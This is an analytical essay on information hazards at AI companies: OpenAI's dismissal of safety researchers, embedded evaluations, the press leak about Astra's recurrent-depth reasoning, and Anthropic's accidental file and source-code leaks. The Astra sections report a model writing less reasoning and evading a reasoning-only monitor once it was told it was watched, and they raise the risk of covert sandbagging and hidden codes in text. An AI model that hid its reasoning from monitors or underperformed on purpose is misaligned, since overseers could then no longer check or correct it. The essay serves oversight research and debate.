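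Wang's account concerns information she received rather than shared. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove her access, but it did not, and she says she could not remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. She accidentally opened one of the executive's sensitive messages, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. Forlini reports that, according to Wang, OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed the executive's email.

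That reason doesn't match the Journal's report that all three shared information with an outside group, though it does fit the word "accessing" in OpenAI's statement to the newspaper. If Wang's account is accurate, the main failure was OpenAI's. A need-to-know rule works only if someone withdraws access when the task ends, and she had asked for hers to be withdrawn. She also reported the mistake within minutes, as a security team would want. Dismissing people for mistakes they report themselves discourages others from reporting theirs. OpenAI may have found more than one opened email, and its reference to a pattern suggests it believes it did.

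### When sharing is the job

The dispute is over what OpenAI had authorised. Korbak and Balesni argue that they broke no confidence, because their work included these conversations. The three do not defend themselves as whistleblowers, which would mean admitting that they had broken one, so the principles in the "Right to Warn" letter and the whistleblower laws are little help here.

Someone who works with an outside evaluator can't always stay silent when in doubt, as most people who hold secrets can, because silence may make the evaluation wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published two days before the news of the dismissals, explains how much evaluators need to know. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while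 the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs.

An evaluator can't check that without learning how the company's systems are arranged, which would also be useful to a thief. If Bloomberg's report is accurate, the information in this case was roughly of that kind. Unlike Aschenbrenner's planning date, it could then have been hazardous as well as confidential. An investigation like METR's would ordinarily cover such information, but nothing public shows that METR was the organisation that received it.

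In an invented example, an evaluator on a six-day visit notices a four-hour gap in a record of what some AI agents did. The company's contact knows the gap exists because the monitoring software doesn't cover one group of machines, but explaining this would reveal a weakness that the company hasn't yet fixed. If the contact says only that the gap is harmless, the evaluator has to take the company's word for it, which an independent investigation is supposed to make unnecessary. The contact could ask a manager, but the answer may arrive after the evaluator has gone home.

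Good judgment helps the contact only up to a point, because the right answer depends on what the evaluator has promised to keep secret, what the company has agreed to show, and who can approve an exception. Most careful people will answer correctly if these terms are written down. Otherwise, two careful people may reach different answers, and the employer will decide afterwards which of them was indiscreet.

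For this reason, much depends on whether the policies were "clear", as OpenAI says, or still in development, as the researchers say. Both could be true, since a general ban on sharing sensitive information without approval can be clear while the procedure for getting approval changes from week to week. In that situation, a cautious employee would ask for each approval in writing. The letter says that Balesni checked in with his managers. It doesn't say the same of Korbak, but it gives each of them only a few sentences, so the omission is weak evidence that Korbak didn't check.

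Like Aschenbrenner, the researchers appeal to norms as well as policies. Norms are a poor defence against a written rule, but most people learn from them what a rule means in practice. If managers watched these conversations for months without objecting, they taught their staff that the conversations were allowed.

### The terms for outside assessors

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company. Anthropic had just made a similar promise. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and said they worried that it would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access.

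OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four organisations would take part in the first round: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The fear about METR therefore proved wrong. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The fear about access was more accurate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had invited credible assessors without being forced to, but agreed that the terms do not fulfil Altman's promise. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with these limits, since any company's lawyers and security staff would probably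 have narrowed so broad a promise.

The new terms supply some of what was missing in the summer by setting rules about who may tell whom what. Apollo Research has the most detailed rules on conversations with staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

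In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Apollo explains that it can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

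Transluce's six-week pilot begins in early December. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot and will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's answers. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

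OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The company under assessment is therefore choosing its assessors partly for their discretion. Transluce does not explain how the screening works. It would be reasonable to check for past leaks, but not to treat public criticism of OpenAI as a warning sign.

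These rules would have made Korbak's position somewhat safer, because an employee on the approved list knows that talking to the assessors is allowed, and a careless remark can't reach the public until someone has confirmed it. But the terms that Apollo and Transluce describe mainly cover what assessors may publish. They include much less about what an approved employee may tell an assessor, which may have been the point in dispute. The rules would not have helped Balesni, since talks about commitments between companies are not assessments.

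The rules also mean that an employee who is not on the list can no longer quietly tell Apollo about something alarming, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". She said that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. It added that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

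By 4 December Apollo itself was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The narrower pilot might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. If so, OpenAI has been too secretive for the assessment to work. Apollo could at least complain in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

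### Fear and trust inside the company

Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they did before. If employees know that three people lost their jobs over outside contacts but not which contacts or why, the safe course is to avoid outside contacts altogether. The most careful employees, whom an evaluator would most like to talk to, will probably withdraw furthest. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals show the danger of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves.

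The evidence for the fear is thin. It comes from the three researchers, who were well placed to hear from former colleagues but also had an interest in the claim. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on the pace of AI development, which supports their description of the old culture as open but can't show what happened to it after the dismissals.

OpenAI answered that it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". Safety staff see the weaknesses of unreleased models and of the systems around them. If executives come to expect leaks, they will show these things to fewer people, and outside evaluators will learn less too. By that argument, removing someone who really has mishandled information protects openness for everyone else. The researchers also appeal to trust, writing that people close to the risks need to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with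 each other and with outsiders.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for all three dismissals and still have frightened the remaining employees, because this sort of fear comes from not knowing what conduct could get them dismissed. OpenAI's vagueness is therefore hard to defend inside the company, since it could tell employees which rule the three broke and what kind of conduct broke it without repeating sensitive information. Forlini reports that OpenAI sent staff an internal memo. If the memo explained this, employees have less reason for fear than it would seem from the public argument.

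On the public evidence, the researchers' claim about fear is plausible but untested. OpenAI is right that safety teams need trust, but that doesn't show these three people betrayed it. As in Aschenbrenner's case, a later employer would learn little from the dismissal alone.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful document would be the text of OpenAI's policies from the summer of 2026, with the date of every change. Judging Korbak's case would also require OpenAI's agreement with METR and his messages to METR's staff. If the agreement covered the subjects he discussed, and he used an approved channel, the charge he reports would fail. METR could confirm what information it received and whether it had requested it.

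The important evidence in Balesni's case is the materials before and after he removed details, and any message in which a manager approved sending them. Wang's account is the easiest to check. Email logs would show whether she opened one sensitive message or many, and IT records would show when she asked for her access to be removed. The executive could confirm how soon she reported the mistake.

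Settling Balesni's claim about OpenAI's motive would still require a comparison with employees outside the safety teams. His explanation becomes much more likely if people who shared similar details with business partners kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account becomes more convincing if it dismissed them too or had already warned the three researchers in writing.

Much of this evidence can't be published without revealing the information OpenAI wants to protect. The Safety and Security Committee could examine it privately and publish only its conclusions. The researchers addressed their letter to the committee, among others, and it is already due to receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Outside pressure might also lead OpenAI to disclose part of the record. Casar said he would send the company a demand for transparency, and California's attorney general subpoenaed it in the week of the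 dismissals, although that inquiry concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks.

The claim about fear needs different evidence, such as an anonymous staff survey or a count of the safety concerns employees raised before and after October. The assessors, Apollo and Transluce, may provide some of it, since both can describe the limits on their work and could report whether OpenAI's employees were still willing to talk to them.

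## The press report on a reasoning technique in OpenAI's Astra model

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Its three reporters wrote that a technique called recurrent depth had improved Astra's performance, and that models built with it would reveal less of their thinking. They relied on a person with knowledge of Astra's development, who has not been publicly identified. In their October letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source. The source warned the public that a safety check might be weakening, but also told OpenAI's competitors what might improve their own models.

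### How recurrent depth works

A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. The number of layers, or depth, limits how much the model can work out before it writes the next token. On a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate step, reads it back and continues, much as a person does long division. These written steps are the chain of thought that Balesni wanted companies to keep readable.

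A model with recurrent depth sends its intermediate results through some of the same layers again before it chooses a token. For example, a model with 60 layers that runs the middle 20 three times does 100 layers' worth of computation while storing only 60. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But a model that can work out more before writing needs to write less, and the intermediate results are long lists of numbers that nobody can reliably interpret. Safety researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

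The number of loops matters a great deal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that the loops run within the choice of a single token, not from one position in the text to the next. A model that loops three times must still write out any reasoning that takes much longer than three loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, adds that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning, and that building a bigger model would have the same effect as reusing them.

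Raschka's comparison is a good argument against the idea that looping is uniquely sinister, but it is less reassuring about the future because loops are easier to add than layers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a paper on a similar design, notes that a user can increase the number of loops in a finished model without adding any parameters. Companies could therefore go from a few loops to many without the expense of building a much larger model.

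### What OpenAI disclosed at the launch

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's written reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. This monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and left out more of the evidence.

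In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy storage system. A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was watching. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

OpenAI also measured how well models control what they write while reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters. At one typical length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the models on mathematics problems without written reasoning, and rated the problems by how long they take people. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take about 31 minutes, while Sol reached that rate only on problems that take under 4 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have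 seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that if Astra covertly underperformed on a test, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This warning is more detailed and worrying than the one in the press, and contains very little that would help a rival build a better model. OpenAI could describe what had happened to monitoring without explaining how it had built Astra.

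It said much less about the cause. About four hours after The Information's story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Hashim observes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed the story and said it had not deliberately made Astra write less.

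Pachocki gave his reasons a few days later in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. He added that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long blog post on the system card, argues that general progress probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the decline was larger than earlier trends would suggest. It lists recurrent depth as one of several possible causes.

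A later OpenAI study makes the company's account look incomplete, though not false. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) links that control to reinforcement learning and to training data written by models. But it also reports that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, which weakens monitoring in a different way. The Information's reporters were therefore right about the direction of the effect, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it was in Astra.

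### The reaction from safety researchers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and said the investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. He inferred from the article that OpenAI was using only a limited amount of recurrence, and worried mainly that companies would scale it up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

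The red line owed much to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They called the ability to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Pachocki and Greenblatt were both co-authors.

Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth changed some minds within hours. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the story "very bad if true" but now called the clarification "great news". Kokotajlo, who runs the same group, thanked Pachocki but urged him to help set an industry standard. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained an unmonitorable model would be among the darkest in AI so far, but that "this day is not today". Wang called for a commitment between companies to avoid neuralese.

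Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several experts were less afraid of Astra itself than of the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. If they are right, publicising the technique could help bring about the outcome they fear.

### What one more disclosure added

The story contained at least two pieces of information, and Aird's test of potency and rarity gives a different answer for each.

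The first was that Astra would be harder to monitor. This is significant, but OpenAI published it in far more detail two days later. OpenAI could hardly have run all those tests in two days, so it had presumably planned to publish them anyway, which would mean the public learned this only about two days sooner because of the story. The story did name a possible cause, which gave outsiders something specific to ask about, and it apparently prompted Pachocki to reveal Astra's approximate depth. That figure made it easier for outsiders to judge how far OpenAI had taken the technique.

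The second was that OpenAI used recurrent depth, an idea that was already public. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* traces the reuse of layers to a 2019 design, the Universal Transformer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues had trained a language model this way for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), and according to The Information, OpenAI's approach resembled theirs. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which appeared the month before the story, cites several more papers on looped models. Raschka also names Nanbeige 4.2 as a model already using the approach. A blogger at flyingpenguin, in *OpenAI Astra "Secret Technique" Actually a Decade Old*, mocked the idea that any of this was secret.

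Rivals still learned from the story which published idea a market leader had thought worth using in its best model. This was useful because a company planning an expensive training run must choose among many published ideas, and plenty of them work in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Geiping and colleagues had trained only one model at scale and described their models as "still a proof-of-concept". The story therefore created an attention hazard, and the Navier–Stokes case suggests that even a rumour of success can be enough to redirect a laboratory's effort.

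But the gain to rivals was probably modest. They could test looping on small models with little compute, and the story did not report how much it had improved Astra. Nathan Calvin, commenting on X, expected other companies to find the technique soon anyway. Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later, so the story may only have revealed early something the company meant to disclose.

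The report could also have done harm if readers misunderstood it. If rivals concluded that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might have done the same. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, said a race started by such a false belief would be "incredibly stupid". Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but a true report that readers exaggerate can do the same damage. Pachocki's correction reduced this danger, but it also revealed to rivals roughly how deep OpenAI's best model is.

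Leaving out the technique's name would not clearly have been better. If the reporters had written only that a new method let Astra do more hidden reasoning, competitors would have learned less. But outside experts would have had no way to judge the danger, and the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's word. Because Raschka and a researcher who posts as xuan knew which technique was involved and how it worked, they could argue that people were overreacting.

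Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to such reporting in principle. He would neither confirm nor deny the story, but argued that publishing the technical methods behind leading models spreads their capabilities. He wanted intense private debate before any such disclosure, and an "extraordinary" public interest to justify it. His concern about capabilities is reasonable, though a company has commercial reasons to keep its methods private whether or not they are dangerous. By his standard, the case for revealing the decline in monitoring two days early is weak. The case for naming the technique is somewhat stronger, because a leading company was adopting a kind of design that many researchers in the field had warned about.

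The source's discretion is harder to assess because no public information shows whether this person had first raised the concern inside OpenAI, or whether they knew the system card was coming. Someone who knew the company was about to publish the decline would have had much less reason to go to the press than someone who thought it would stay hidden.

### Ways to warn without passing on the method

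A company could publish a number that describes the risk and keep the design to itself. Pachocki's figure for depth was a crude version of this. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a more careful measure, which estimates how much step-by-step thinking an architecture allows without readable text. The measure is designed to exclude some choices made late in training, so a model with a good score could still write misleading notes. But companies could use it to agree on a limit without first showing each other their designs.

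A regulator could also receive the details in private. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had asked developers to assess and report how easily people can monitor their models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that under the EU's code of practice, AI developers file this report with the AI Office. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wanted independent experts to scrutinise companies' architectural decisions and tell the government and the public candidly what they believed. He complained that people were arguing about Astra online with almost no reliable information.

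Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another commentator, agreed, but pointed out that until such audits exist, shouting on social media is what the world will have. The same applies to leaks, since an employee who can go to a trustworthy auditor has a much weaker excuse for going to a reporter.

### Should safety researchers publish work that helps capabilities?

Safety researchers face a milder version of this problem whenever they write a paper. In 2023 the debate was mainly about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the research but argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that if researchers came to understand models well enough to improve them substantially, they should keep those findings private.

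Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan replied to such concerns the same month in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They thought there was no general answer, because findings differ in how much they help safety and capabilities. They recommended publishing most low-risk work widely and first showing riskier work to a small group of trusted people. This is sensible, but researchers have to guess what a finding is useful for before anyone has tried to use it.

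Three years later, the argument for openness about interpretability is stronger in one respect. As written reasoning becomes less reliable, companies need another way to check their models, and looking inside them is an obvious candidate. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon predicted that such methods would match or beat the monitoring of written reasoning within a year. Greenblatt doubted that they would work so soon, unless written reasoning had by then lost nearly all its value. Charles Foster remarked that anyone who wants to rely on these methods has to help develop and prove them. Outsiders can't do much of that if a few companies keep the best results to themselves. The old worry remains, though, because people who learn how a model solves problems may also learn how to make it solve them better.

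Pachocki's essay also suggests that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of work. He describes progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do the right thing, as "very intertwined with general AI progress". His first example is training models on human feedback, which made them safer and was also key to making them useful assistants. His second is monitoring written reasoning, which became possible only because companies had built models that reason in writing. A rule against publishing anything that helps capabilities would therefore have suppressed some of the most useful safety work. But people can also use this history as an excuse to publish almost anything.

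Even warnings about hidden reasoning can point readers toward it. According to The Information, the 2025 joint paper cited Geiping and colleagues' work while urging companies to preserve readable reasoning. The citation probably did little harm, since the work was already public and a warning about an unnamed design would have been hard to act on. The risk is harder to judge for a post written after the Astra story. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that one variant of looping could let models carry on hidden reasoning for much longer than the number of loops suggests. Safety researchers need to know this if they are going to rely on limits to depth, but the same information would help anyone who wanted to get around those limits.

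The blog post on Astra's system card was more cautious about a related question. Its author discusses whether a model could invent a code for hiding its thoughts in ordinary text, but declines to work out a solution because that would create an information hazard. Readers can still follow the argument that the danger may be close, partly because a claim about how soon something might happen needs less detail than a claim that a specific safeguard fails.

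### Information in a race between AI developers

The kind of race rivals are in partly determines whether it is dangerous to help them, or merely to tell them how they are doing. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, presents a mathematical model in which several actors race to implement a powerful technology that could cause a disaster affecting all of them. Each can improve its performance in the race by giving up some safety. The model compares what happens when nobody's capability is known, when each actor knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's.

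When capabilities are public, actors who discover that they are far apart compete less, since the leader has room to be careful and the others have little chance of catching up. But actors who discover that they are close have more reason to cut corners. Using an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues (2016) found that public information was more dangerous than private information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager show that this holds only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance gives a much larger chance of winning.

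A standard formula for contests illustrates the idea. If two actors have performance $x$ and $y$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{x^r}{x^r+y^r},$$

where a larger $r$ means a more decisive race. With $r=1$, an actor whose performance is 10% better wins about 52% of the time, so sacrificing safety for that last 10% gains very little. With $r=50$, the same actor wins about 99% of the time, and the temptation is enormous. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, more decisive races are at least as dangerous under most assumptions. As races become less decisive, the calming effect of public information comes to outweigh the other, and everyone is better off knowing where they stand.

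The Astra story doesn't fit this model exactly, because it revealed a method as well as something about OpenAI's position. A method can help a lagging company catch up, which makes a close race more likely, and a close race is the dangerous case when the race is decisive. The system card's monitoring figures do much less to close the gap, so under this model there is more reason to hesitate over revealing methods than over publishing warnings of that kind. The model leaves out the main reason for giving a warning, which is that it can lead to regulation or an agreement between companies.

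In the model, a race is also more dangerous when the eventual loser has a larger effect on safety relative to the winner. This is due to moral hazard, in which actors take more risks because others bear part of the harm. It matters for recurrent depth because a company can cause a disaster without winning the race. OpenAI may use only a few loops, while a struggling competitor that read about them adds many more and can no longer see what its model is planning.

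## Anthropic's accidental releases of internal files in 2026

The leak to The Information about Astra was deliberate. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accidentally released far more internal material in two incidents five days apart. The company attributed both to human error, but the details suggest that the main problem was the systems its staff were using rather than a lack of careful people.

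### The unpublished website files

Anthropic kept the drafts, images and documents for its website in a content management system, the software a company uses to publish web pages. As Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, the system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private, even if no page on the website linked to it. Anyone with some technical knowledge could query the system for its public files and open them without logging in.

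Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, each found the material. Fortune had asked Pauwels to assess it, and he counted nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published. Many were discarded banners and logos. The files also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos.

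Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) quotes the draft at length. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give some organisations early access so they could strengthen their code first.

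Fortune told Anthropic about the store on 26 March, and the company closed it the same day. A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", said Anthropic's AI tools had played no part, and described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data or the company's core systems. Anthropic also confirmed it was testing a new model with a small group of customers.

The draft itself probably did little harm. The passages that Fortune published warn of a capability without describing any particular flaw. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic evidently meant to publish something like it, and it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The main effect was that rivals learned a little sooner that Anthropic thought it was ahead, which could encourage them to speed up. But the harm was small partly by luck, because the system handled all files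 the same way regardless of their sensitivity, and would have exposed a list of unfixed software flaws if someone had attached one to a draft.

### The source code of Claude Code

The second error involved Claude Code, Anthropic's popular AI coding tool. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of code packages. A company that wants to keep its source code private normally publishes only a compressed version that is very hard to read. Its developers trace bugs using a source map, a file that links the compressed version back to the original. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with the source map included.

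The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the exposed code and posted about it on X on 31 March. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the post drew millions of views, and within hours people had copied the whole codebase to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the codebase contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. According to *Inside Claude Code*, people had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. Anthropic then sent copyright notices to GitHub, which also briefly took down some unrelated projects.

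Anthropic described this as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Claude's model weights also stayed private. Still, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, judged this error potentially more damaging to the company than the first. Much of Claude Code's usefulness comes from its harness, the software around the model that guides its use of other tools and limits what it may do. Competitors could study the harness and copy its best ideas. Paz worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems might also help skilled attackers work around its safeguards. If so, some of the code was hazardous as well as confidential, though no one has publicly shown such an attack.

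The people who found the two errors handled them differently. Fortune contacted Anthropic before publishing, so the store was closed by the time most people heard of it. Shou, however, announced the other error publicly on X. A private message might have given Anthropic time to withdraw the package before many people found it, although the file was already in a public registry and other users could have spotted it.

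### Defaults and careful people

Anthropic has not publicly identified anyone responsible for either error. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that the release process had a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated". In a passage quoted by ITPro, he added that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and that a team should blame the process, culture or infrastructure. He said nobody had lost their job over it.

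Paz was more critical and thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If that is true, the employee is less to blame, but the process looks worse because the safeguards were followed and still let the source map through. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in much the same way in February 2025, so the company had a year to add an automatic check. A script that blocks the publication of any package containing a source map would have stopped the second release, even if the person publishing it was tired or rushed.

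The case for better design is even clearer for the website files. Suppose staff upload 300 confidential files to a system that makes files public by default, and remember to change the setting 99% of the time. The chance that at least one file becomes public is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

Even staff who forget only once in a thousand times have about a 26% chance of exposing something. A person who doesn't know the setting exists will expose every file, however discreet they are in conversation.

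If files are private by default and someone forgets to change the setting, a picture that should appear on the website doesn't, and someone notices and fixes it. With a public default, nothing looks wrong until an outsider finds the files. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can now automate the search for exposed files, so a company can no longer expect that nobody will look for them.

This weakens the case for selecting people by discretion. Selection can lower the error rate somewhat, but changing the default protects the company when anyone it has already hired forgets. A culture of secrecy evidently doesn't prevent this sort of accident, since Apple, which is famously secretive, has made similar mistakes. In 2018 it revealed the names of new iPhones through a file on its website, and in 2025 it shipped a redesigned App Store site with debugging files that let anyone read the code.

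Cherny's rule is useful for finding out what went wrong, but taken literally it is too lenient. Someone who repeatedly skips a step they know about is careless, even if the step should have been automated. Nothing public suggests that anyone at Anthropic did this.

The better reply to the argument from design is that settings govern only the channels a company controls. They can keep a draft private, but an employee still has to judge how much detail it needs and whether a colleague on another team should see it. Settings also have no effect on what an employee tells a friend over dinner. Tight controls can make judgment worse if staff start to assume that anything the system lets them send is safe. Discretion matters most in these situations, so an employer who wants to justify selecting for it should cite them rather than a misconfigured website.

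### Accidents and loose talk

In an accident, a person discloses something without meaning to disclose anything. In loose talk, the person means to speak but misjudges what to say or who will hear it. In theft, a person deliberately takes information, knowing that the owner would object. The email that Jasmine Wang says she opened by mistake at OpenAI would be an accident, while the complaint about Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document was that he had misjudged what outsiders could see. News reports tend to call all of these leaks, which makes them look like evidence of the same fault.

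Some accidents involve more personal carelessness than Anthropic's did. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes how an employee of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a private key (in effect a password for programs) on GitHub. For two months, anyone could have used it to query private models that xAI had apparently customised for data from Musk's other companies. The employee should not have posted the key, but Caturegli, a security researcher quoted in the article, also blamed weak key management and poor monitoring. If the key had been set to expire after a day, it would have been usable for a day at most.

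An interview cannot be fixed in this way. In January 2026 Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer who had worked at xAI for less than a year, spent 71 minutes describing the company on the podcast *Relentless*. He said that xAI had sped up the construction of a data centre by using temporary permits intended for carnivals. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* reports that he had left the company by the following week.

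The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Business Insider's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk* notes that it isn't clear whether the interview had anything to do with Ghori's departure, and neither he nor xAI would comment. It is also unclear what the company had allowed him to discuss. If he had no permission, the carnival remark is a good example of careless talk. He apparently said it to amuse a host, and it could embarrass his employer or interest a regulator, but it would not help anyone build a weapon or a better model. People living near the data centre might be glad to know about the permits, but Ghori doesn't seem to have been trying to warn them.

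An employer can also be unreasonable about what it considers indiscreet. Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, listed the best AI models for coding in a post on X and included Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released. xAI asked him to delete the post because the model was confidential, and he resigned. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird"* points out that Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public. If De Kraker's account is complete, he revealed almost nothing, and a later employer would be wrong to hold the episode against him.

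### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In 2022, he began copying confidential documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives the prosecution's account of the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started to found another. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs into an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

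According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors also accused him of hiding his conduct by lying to an investigator about having Google's files and asking a former intern to swipe his badge at the office while he was in China. Google locked him out of its network after learning that he had presented his startup to potential investors there. His lawyers said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. They also argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough to make them trade secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and the confidentiality labels were incoherent.

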